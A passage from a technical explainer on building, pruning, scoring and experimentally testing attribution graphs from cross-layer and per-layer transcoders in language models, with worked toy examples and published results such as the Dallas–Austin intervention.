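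Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for a few hundred active features per token. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025) suggest training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. Their report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, covers replications by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Per-layer or cross-layer

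A CLT is much larger than a per-layer transcoder with the same number of features. In a 16-layer model, a CLT feature has between 16 decoder vectors (first layer) and one (last layer), for an average of 8.5, while every feature in a per-layer transcoder has one.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce smaller graphs than per-layer transcoders. When several layers amplify the same information, per-layer transcoders need a similar feature in each layer, while a CLT can use a single feature that writes to all of them. This shortens the chains of features in the graph, but it may also skip steps that the model takes.

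Which design is more efficient depends on what a comparison holds equal. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) gives every method the same number of features per layer. This gives the CLT extra parameters, so the paper reports training time. Ameisen and colleagues compared the designs at equal training compute and found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others, since a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance.

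Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, even when both had the same number of parameters. They judged the designs by replacement score, roughly the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. Per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who lacks the resources for a CLT.

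Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who present the open-source training library *CLT-Forge*, report an actual run for Llama 3.2 1B that produced about a million features in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

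Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer over hundreds of millions of tokens, which took up about 20 terabytes in that run before compression reduced them to about 4. Skipping the usual shuffling of tokens saves space because the activations can then be computed as needed. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, but Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report little effect on the finished transcoder, although training was less stable.

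### Fitting the replacement to the prompt

When the trained transcoder replaces the MLP layers, its errors build up because earlier errors alter the inputs to later layers, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations. The local replacement model corrects these errors for one prompt by using three things from a run of the original model.

The first is the transcoder's error at each layer and token position:

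$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}.$$

Adding the error vector to the transcoder's prediction restores the MLP layer's true output. The graph represents this vector as an error node, which has no incoming arrows because the vector is a constant.

The attention patterns also come from the original run. An attention head computes a weight $\alpha_{c' \to c}$ for how much position $c$ draws on each position $c'$, and adds

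$$\sum_{c'} \alpha_{c' \to c}\, OV\, \mathbf{x}_{c'}$$

to the residual stream at $c$, where $OV$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Normally the weights depend on the residual stream in a complicated way. Once they are fixed numbers, which the graph takes as given, doubling what is at position $c'$ doubles what the head copies from it.

Finally, the local replacement model reuses the normalisation factors from the original model's run on the prompt. Before each layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so doubling the stream would normally leave the result unchanged, but it doubles the result when the divisor is fixed. Fixing the divisor makes no difference at the original activations, but is one reason the local replacement model responds differently from the original model when someone changes them.

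### Choosing what to explain

An attribution graph is traced back from a target, usually the logit of the token that the model predicted. The main public library for building these graphs, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), traces back by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability.

Explaining the difference between two logits is often more informative than explaining a single logit. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that raises every logit by 1 has no effect on the prediction. That feature would appear as a positive influence in a graph of one logit, but in a graph of "are" minus "is", its effects on the two logits would cancel out.

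The same method works for any target that is the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed vector. One example is the score of a linear probe, $\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$, where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a direction in the residual stream that indicates whether the model represents some concept. In 2025 Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath listed other targets, such as linear probes, as an open question.

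In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues use a method they call concept-targeted attribution. In their example, a prompt quotes a toxic message in a harassment report and then continues "The platform...", and the model may predict "removed". A graph of that logit explains the harmless continuation but doesn't directly show how the model recognised the toxic message. A graph of a toxicity probe's score is meant to show how the model recognised it.

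To make each probe, they averaged the residual stream over texts with the concept and over texts without it, and subtracted one average from the other. They chose the layer where the average score on texts with the concept rose most steeply, since a probe at a late layer may be accurate only because the residual stream still carries information from much earlier layers.

They then compared graphs of probes with graphs of logits in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing those found only in the logit graph changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8. A probe's graph is therefore more useful than a logit's for finding out whether a model recognised something.

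Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits, but their results suggest more overlap. Removing the features shared by both graphs lowered the toxicity score slightly more, to 36.5, and changed the token 38% of the time. For a truthfulness probe, removing the shared features lowered the score by 38.9, compared with 12.0 for the features found only in the probe's graph. Removing the probe-only features also changed the token in a quarter of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only features had no measurable effect on the truthfulness score, but the probe there was only 55% accurate, so it may not have detected truthfulness at all.

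A probe's graph explains the probe's direction, which may not match the concept the probe is named after. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected the type of text. One of the features that best indicated falsehood responded to place names, and the test data contained many false statements about cities. Even a faithful graph of such a probe could mislead someone who took the probe's name literally.

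### Computing the edges

Every edge in the graph is an activation multiplied by a weight. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its direct contribution to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

For two features at the same token with only the residual stream between them, this is the product that Dunefsky and colleagues used. The general formula also covers attention and the several decoders of a CLT feature:

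$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The Jacobian matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at one place affects it at another, with all the nonlinear parts held constant.

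This matrix is a sum over every path that information could take:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i.$$

Each path $p$ moves up one layer at a time. At each step $\pi_i$, it either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by $\alpha_{c' \to c}\, OV$ and may move it to a later token.

Suppose a feature on "Dallas" is separated from a feature on the last token of the prompt by a single attention layer with two heads. The residual stream never moves between tokens, so there are only two paths, one through each head. The first head attends to "Dallas" with a weight of 0.7, and the second with a weight of 0.1. If the source's decoder vector, after passing through each head's $OV$ matrix, has a dot product with the target's encoder vector of 1.0 for the first head and −2.0 for the second,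 then

$$w_{s \to t} = 0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times (-2.0) = 0.5.$$

The graph shows only this total, so a reader cannot tell that two heads were involved or that one worked against the other. For the same reason, an edge doesn't show which of a CLT feature's decoders carried the influence.

A real model has too many paths to list, but a backward pass, the procedure normally used to compute gradients in training, adds them all up at once. It starts from the target's encoder vector and works back through the original model, treating the attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs as constants. The gradient must stop at the MLP outputs because the transcoder's features now represent what the MLP layers do. If it also passed through the MLP neurons, the graph would count their influence twice.

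The backward pass produces a vector for every earlier layer and position. The edge from a source is the dot product of that vector with the source's decoder vector, multiplied by the source's activation. For an error node, the error vector replaces the activation and decoder vector, and for a token, the token's embedding replaces them. One backward pass therefore gives all the edges into one target, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.

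A 20-token prompt with about a hundred active features per token has about 2,000 features and needs about as many backward passes. By default, *circuit-tracer* runs these in batches of 256. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and repeatedly trace back from whichever features have the most influence so far. They stop at a set number of features and treat the unexplored ones as errors.

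The edges are exact, but only for the local replacement model. Marks and colleagues used gradient estimates for the edges between autoencoder features.

### A toy graph

A small invented graph shows how the numbers fit together. It has one token, two features called A and B, and one logit.

| Node | Inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | Token 1.5, error 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | Feature A 1.2, error 0.3 | 1.5 |
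| Logit | Feature A 0.6, feature B 2.1, error 0.3 | 3.0 |

The inputs are the edges, and dividing each edge by the activation of its source gives the weight:

$$w_{A \to B} = \frac{1.2}{2.0} = 0.6, \qquad w_{A \to \text{logit}} = \frac{0.6}{2.0} = 0.3, \qquad w_{B \to \text{logit}} = \frac{2.1}{1.5} = 1.4.$$

Now suppose someone removes A by setting its activation to zero. The logit loses A's direct contribution of 0.6. B also loses 1.2 of its input, so its activation falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and this costs the logit another $1.4 \times 1.2 = 1.68$. The graph therefore predicts that removing A will lower the logit by

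$$0.6 + 1.68 = 2.28,$$

from 3.0 to 0.72. Someone who looked only at the arrow from A to the logit would expect a fall of 0.6, about a quarter of the predicted effect.

The prediction assumes that B stays active with an input of only 0.3. It also assumes that the errors stay the same, although changing A in the original model could affect the parts of the computation they represent.

### Why the output always matches

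The local replacement model matches the original model on the prompt it was built for, however poor the transcoder. Both models start from the same token embeddings. In each layer, the attention heads receive the same input and use the same patterns, so they add the same vectors. The transcoder then predicts $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$, and the error node adds $\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$. The sum is $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ for any prediction, even zero or random values, so the next layer also receives the same input, and so on up to the logits.

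Suppose another transcoder has feature A from the toy graph but never learned feature B. The 2.1 that B contributed becomes part of the error, so the logit's inputs are 0.6 from A and 2.4 from errors, which still total 3.0. Because error nodes have no inputs, this graph predicts that removing A will lower the logit by only 0.6, instead of the first graph's 2.28. Both graphs match the model's output exactly, but at least one is wrong about how the model would respond to removing A.

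*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows the same thing in real models. It changed one fact in a model's weights, then built graphs for the edited model using the transcoder trained on the original. The error nodes still guarantee an exact match, but on prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 because more of the influence came from error nodes. The score hardly changed on prompts about other facts.

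Without error nodes, a match between the two models' outputs is some evidence of faithfulness, but a closer match need not mean a better graph. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe an attempt to fine-tune GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

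The exact match is still useful for checking software. If the inputs to a node don't add up to its value, the code has a mistake.

### Public tools and supported models

Anthropic released the *circuit-tracer* library in May 2025, along with a web interface on the interpretability site Neuronpedia that requires no programming. Hanna and colleagues used the library to reproduce the Dallas example in Gemma 2 2B, and also found features for Texas in that model. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B, and up to 40 for larger models.

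The documentation for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* and the library's release notes, Decode Research's *Releases*, list ready-made transcoders for these models:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Yes | Some |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yes | None listed |
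| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | Yes |

Since January 2026, the library has also been able to load other Hugging Face Transformers models if the user specifies where their components are (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). The user still needs a transcoder for the model. A February release added support for any token or direction as a target, so building a graph for a probe no longer requires custom code.

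The Gemma 3 transcoders come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Many are skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from the MLP layer's input to its output. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that this connection improved reconstruction in GPT-2 but generally didn't improve the replacement score.

Before version 0.3.1, released in January 2026, the *circuit-tracer* library ignored the skip connection in skip transcoders when it calculated errors, which made the error nodes and their outgoing edges too large. Graphs built using skip transcoders with earlier versions need to be recomputed. Older graphs of Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 1B may be affected, depending on which version produced them.

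In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users can now generate graphs for Qwen3 1.7B with separate nodes for attention features. Users can also see which earlier features made an attention feature attend to a particular token.

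## Pruning the graph and scoring how much it accounts for

Most attribution graphs are too large to read without pruning. A graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features (Birardi and Paulo, 2025, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*), and an experienced researcher may need about two hours to read one. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Researchers also use influence to calculate two scores for how much of the output the features account for.

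### Influence

The influence of one node on another is the share of the target's input that comes from the source, summed over all the paths between them. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge with its absolute value, so that a contribution of −2 counts as much as one of +2. They then divide each edge by the total of all the edges into the same target:

$$S_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}.$$

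The shares coming into each node now add up to 1. In the toy graph from the previous section, feature A received 1.5 from the token and 0.5 from an error, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Feature B's shares are 0.8 from A and 0.2 from an error. The logit's shares are 0.2 from A, 0.7 from B and 0.1 from an error.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The token reaches the logit by two paths, one through A alone and one through A and then B:

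$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.15 + 0.42 = 0.57.$$

The token's influence on the logit is therefore 0.57.

A real graph has too many paths to list, but matrix multiplication adds them up. If $S$ is the matrix of shares, $S^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $S^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The matrix of total influence is

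$$T = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forwards through the model, so every path has a limited length. Multiplying $I + S + S^2 + \cdots$ by $I - S$ cancels every term except $I$, which gives the closed form on the right. (Papers usually write $A$ and $B$ for these two matrices, but those letters already name features in the toy graph.) When a graph explains several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on each, weighted by the token's probability.

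| Node in the toy graph | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.76 |
| Feature B | 0.70 |
| Token | 0.57 |
| Error into A | 0.19 |
| Error into B | 0.14 |
| Error into the logit | 0.10 |

The influences of the token and the three errors add up to 1, because every path to the logit starts at one of them. The features lie in the middle of paths, so their influence overlaps with that of the nodes before them.

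### Pruning nodes, then edges

The usual procedure ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the total influence. In the toy graph, the total is 2.46. Feature A, feature B and the token together account for 2.03, or 83%, so pruning removes all three error nodes.

The pruned graph looks like a graph without errors, although errors supply 43% of the influence on the logit. A reader therefore can't judge the size of the errors by looking for error nodes in a pruned graph.

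The next step scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total. In the toy graph, this keeps all four remaining edges. The *circuit-tracer* library uses the same thresholds, 80% and 98%, by default, according to the documentation by Hanna and colleagues. It also traces back from at most 7,500 features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the same settings, on the grounds that the features left out are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

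Pruning typically cuts the number of edges about 500-fold and the number of nodes by much less. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to get graphs of a readable size, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. Even so, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens, with the rest coming from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write it as

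$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} T_{y,e},$$

where $y$ is the logit and $E$ is the set of token nodes. A path that starts at a token can only pass through features on its way to the logit, so the score measures how much of the influence someone could trace all the way back to the prompt. In the toy graph it is 0.57.

The completeness score gives partial credit to paths that start at an error. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the fraction of its input that comes from tokens and features. Completeness is the average of these fractions, weighted by each node's influence on the logit:

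$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v T_{y,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v T_{y,v}}.$$

The logit itself has a weight of 1. For the toy graph this gives

$$\frac{0.76 \times 0.75 + 0.70 \times 0.80 + 1 \times 0.90}{0.76 + 0.70 + 1} = \frac{2.03}{2.46} \approx 0.83.$$

The scores differ because errors compound along a path in the replacement score but not in completeness. Suppose every node in a graph gets 90% of its input from tokens and features. Completeness is then 0.9 however deep the graph is. The replacement score is $0.9^3$, or 0.73, if every path from the tokens has three steps, but only 0.48 if every path has seven.

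Either score can also measure the loss from pruning. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues do this by adding each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token. Removing feature B from the toy graph turns its contribution of 2.1 to the logit into error and lowers the replacement score from 0.57 to 0.15.

Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym:

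| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, but each of the next two cuts lowers it by about three times as much. Someone who finds a promising mechanism in the 55-node graph can therefore check a larger one for what the default left out.

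### What graphs have scored

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders for their 18-layer research model, with 10 million features each. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph's scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

People often remember these figures, but they describe a single example. Averages over 260 prompts, presented in a chart, show the same trend. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT brought the largest improvement, and adding features brought diminishing gains.

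The two graphs are almost equally complete, so the gap in replacement probably comes mostly from the length of their paths. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If every node got the same share of its input from tokens and features, paths of these lengths would give replacement scores of about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the actual scores. This calculation is rough, but it suggests caution about the CLT's advantage, because shorter paths raise the score whether the CLT gets them by merging repeated information or by skipping steps that the model takes.

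Other groups have reported higher scores for open models. Draye and colleagues give a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported average scores on the same 100 prompts for four ways of training a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base. All four dictionaries had the same number of features. To decide which features are active, JumpReLU uses learned thresholds, while the other three methods keep a fixed number of the strongest.

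| How the CLT selects active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Strongest across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Completeness hardly distinguishes between these methods. The replacement score separates them slightly better, but it also depends on how many features are active. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. The top method's score is more convincing because it had 20% fewer active features than JumpReLU.

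Scores also depend on the prompts. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts where the model correctly predicted the next token, but without near-certainty, and where that token was uncommon and had not appeared earlier. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applied both scores to graphs of 300 conversations, using features that cover a whole turn instead of one token. Both scores rose with conversation length, possibly because longer conversations spread the computation over more features, though the cause is still unknown. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky, even when the models are the same size.

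### Tests without error nodes

A stricter test is to run the full replacement model, without error nodes to correct it, and check whether it predicts the same token as the original model. An early error can corrupt everything computed after it. On this test, the best CLT for the 18-layer model agreed with the original about half the time. To exclude easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

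The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token. The error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total and 235 active per token. The best-known attribution graphs are of Haiku, so they use the less accurate of the two transcoders.

Making a replacement model behave more like the original does not always improve its graphs. In the GPT-2 fine-tuning experiment from the previous section, which Lindsey and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, the replacement score fell slightly as the predictions moved closer to the original's, and the unexplained variance barely changed (0.226 before and 0.23 after). Training can improve the predictions without improving the replacement score because the predictions are compared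 only at the final output, whereas the score depends on how much the errors contribute to every feature along the way. Lindsey and colleagues add that a different balance between the two training objectives might have worked better.

Better reconstruction doesn't always raise the replacement score either. The transcoders in that experiment were skip transcoders, which have an extra linear connection that reduces reconstruction error but also seems to carry forward errors from earlier layers. Only the part of the connection's output that comes from earlier features counts toward the score.

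Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar split between neurons and transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the result with a learned linear map. The adjusted model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. But in graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons.

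Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that the full MLPs would have a replacement score of 1.0. A graph that includes every neuron has no errors, but it is unreadable. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features.

### Supernodes and the diagrams people read

Even a pruned graph is usually too detailed to publish as an explanation, so researchers pick out the nodes that seem important and combine similar ones into supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one supernode.

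Grouping is often necessary because features can be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The label "say 'during'" in a diagram may therefore stand for different features on different prompts.

An arrow between supernodes is a weighted average. Let $p_t$ be the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from the source supernode, and $x_t$ the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own supernode. The strength of the arrow is

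$$\frac{\sum_t x_t\, p_t}{\sum_t x_t},$$

summed over the features in the target supernode. Suppose the target has two features. One gets all its input from outside the group, including 40% from the source. The other gets 80% from its neighbour in the group, and only 10% from the source. The arrow has a strength of $(1 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/1.2 = 0.35$, closer to the value for the first feature, because the second mostly passes on what its neighbour sends.

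Choosing the groups takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. They chose not to score the finished diagrams, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. This is reasonable, but it means the published scores describe much larger graphs than the ones readers see.

Birardi and Paulo scored diagrams of the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, counting everything outside the supernodes as unexplained. A hand-made diagram on Neuronpedia, with 21 features in five supernodes, had a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, so most of the influence in its graph runs along paths that the diagram doesn't fully show. Their own method, which groups features automatically by their activity on a few related prompts, put 458 features into eight supernodes and had a completeness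 of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

The small diagram was still almost as useful for changing the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the other 49 states, turned down the features for each original state and turned up those for Texas, Dallas and Austin. With the Texas features from the hand-made diagram, the model switched to Austin for 38 of the 49 states, compared with 40 for the automatic supernodes and none for random features. Both the hand-made and automatic versions used the automatic method to choose which features to turn down, so comparing them tests only the choice of features to turn up.

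Choosing features by influence alone worked for only 6 states, even with about 100 features per swap. Many influential features presumably help the model answer any question of this kind without affecting which city it names. A diagram can therefore include the features that matter for a narrow question even if it accounts for less than half of the influence, and a larger set chosen by influence can miss them.

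### Opposing effects and false mechanisms

Because the scores use absolute values, they don't reflect whether contributions cancel. Suppose a logit receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error. The features supply nine-tenths of the absolute input, so completeness at this node is 0.9. But the logit's value is only 2, and half of that comes from the error.

Cancellation also affects the influence of individual features. In the toy graph, feature A raises the logit directly and through feature B. If A's direct contribution were −1.68 instead of 0.6, it would exactly offset the indirect one, and the graph would predict no change in the logit from removing A. Yet A's influence would rise from 0.76 to 0.82. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before normalising, but this ignores inhibition. A researcher still needs the signed edges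 to tell whether a node helps or hurts the output.

Both scores measure sufficiency within the local replacement model, so only experiments on the original model can test whether it uses the mechanism in the graph. In Olah's toy example, the transcoder learned one feature that produced the whole memorised answer, although the model calculated each part separately. If that feature reconstructs the answer perfectly, there is no error and both scores are 1.0, even though the mechanism is wrong.

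A low score means that much of the input comes from sources the graph doesn't explain, though the visible part of the graph may still be correct. How serious the gap is depends on where the errors are.

### When error nodes block the explanation

In the malware example from the first section, Claude refused a scrambled request for an office macro that searches for passwords. The graph contained refusal features on the reply's first tokens, but the error nodes on the scrambled words hid what had activated those features.

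The graph is compatible with at least two explanations of the refusal and does not help to decide between them. Claude may have decoded the scrambled words as a description of malware, or it may have refused because the words were scrambled. The difference matters to someone auditing the model's defences, because a defence based on odd spelling would fail against a plainly worded request.

Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised by the errors, because the prompt was very different from typical text and the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity poorly. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often involves unusual inputs such as attempted jailbreaks. Errors on more ordinary prompts arise partly because even a large dictionary doesn't have a feature for every concept the model represents. Lindsey and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that many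 graphs have too many error nodes for anyone to trace the important circuits.

An average score can hide this problem. A graph with a replacement score of 0.6 may answer a question well if its errors are spread thinly or fall on tokens that have little to do with the question, but it is of little use if they fall on the words that decide the answer. It therefore helps to list the most influential error nodes, with their layers and tokens, before pruning removes them. In the toy graph, the largest is the error into feature A, which accounts for 0.19 of the influence on the logit. Someone could still use that graph to study how A affects the logit, but should be careful about claiming that the token alone explains why A was active.

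## Testing the graph by intervening on the model

A graph can have few errors and still show the wrong mechanism. Researchers test for this by changing something inside the original model and checking whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

For example, the two versions of the earlier toy graph matched the model's output equally well but predicted different drops in the logit without feature A. Removing A from the model would show which prediction is closer. If the logit didn't fall, that would be evidence against both versions.

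A good test starts with a prediction of which features and tokens should become stronger or weaker, and which should stay the same. The experimenter then reruns the original model on the same prompt with one feature or group of features changed, and compares the result with the prediction.

The original model has no transcoder features, so changing one means changing what the MLP layers write. To multiply a feature's activation $a_s$ by a factor $M$, the experimenter adds

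$$(M-1)\,a_s\,\mathbf{d}_s$$

to the MLP output, where $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the feature's decoder vector. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a factor of −1 reverses it. Anything the transcoder failed to reconstruct stays as it was. To inject a feature that was inactive on the prompt, the experimenter adds its decoder vector at a chosen strength.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

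A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding the change at each of them as the model runs would count its effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for 1 unit of layer 2's output and 1 unit of layer 3's, and that layer 3 in the original model produces its unit only because it detects the one from layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 already stops layer 3 from producing its unit, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 leaves −1 there instead of 0. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the excess could become large over many layers.

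Their solution is constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs once, from the unperturbed run, and hold the layers at those values:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \quad \text{for } \ell_s \le \ell \le r.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the unperturbed output of layer $\ell$, and $r$ is the last layer of the range the experimenter chose. In the example, the intervention sets both units to 0. After layer $r$, the MLP layers respond normally. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout, so the test leaves out any effect on where the heads attend.

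Choosing $r$ involves a trade-off, because a longer range includes more of what the feature writes but less of how the model responds. For example, if the range covers layers 1 to 5, the change may affect a feature in layer 3, but that feature can't then affect the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, which are fixed. A range that covered every layer would fix all the MLP outputs, so the experiment would not test how the model responds. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, so suppressing them should have less effect once the range extends into those layers.

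An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that their knock-on effects appear there too. But these effects are the replacement model's, and repeatedly encoding and decoding the activations adds errors. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking edges.

### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose the range ends just before a target feature $t$ reads the residual stream. The MLP outputs in between are fixed, so the only change that reaches the target is what the source's own decoder vectors contribute. Leaving normalisation aside, the target's input changes by

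$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\,w_{s \to t} = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}.$$

The result of this experiment is the edge in the graph multiplied by a known number. Because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, agreement between the two is not evidence that the graph is right.

A predicted fall in the target feature's activation is not evidence that the model uses the feature. The experimenter, not the original model, computes the activation by applying the transcoder's encoder vector to the model's residual stream. The activation will fall as predicted whether or not anything in the model responds to that direction.

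A graph's informative predictions are about effects at least two steps from the intervention. If a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C promoting a token, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Whether C and the token's logit also fall depends on how the original MLP layers respond, and they could respond differently from the transcoder.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a prediction can fail beyond the fixed range because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect in the graph doesn't exist in the model. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which are simple to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder's encoder.

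### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known test uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" and a route through Texas to a group of features that promote the output "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate another group, which promotes naming a capital and also promotes "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. They then suppressed each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the Texas features.

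The answers changed in ways consistent with the feature labels. Claude named other state capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and gave completions that weren't capitals when the "say a capital" features were suppressed. These results are more informative than a fall in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage to the model could cause.

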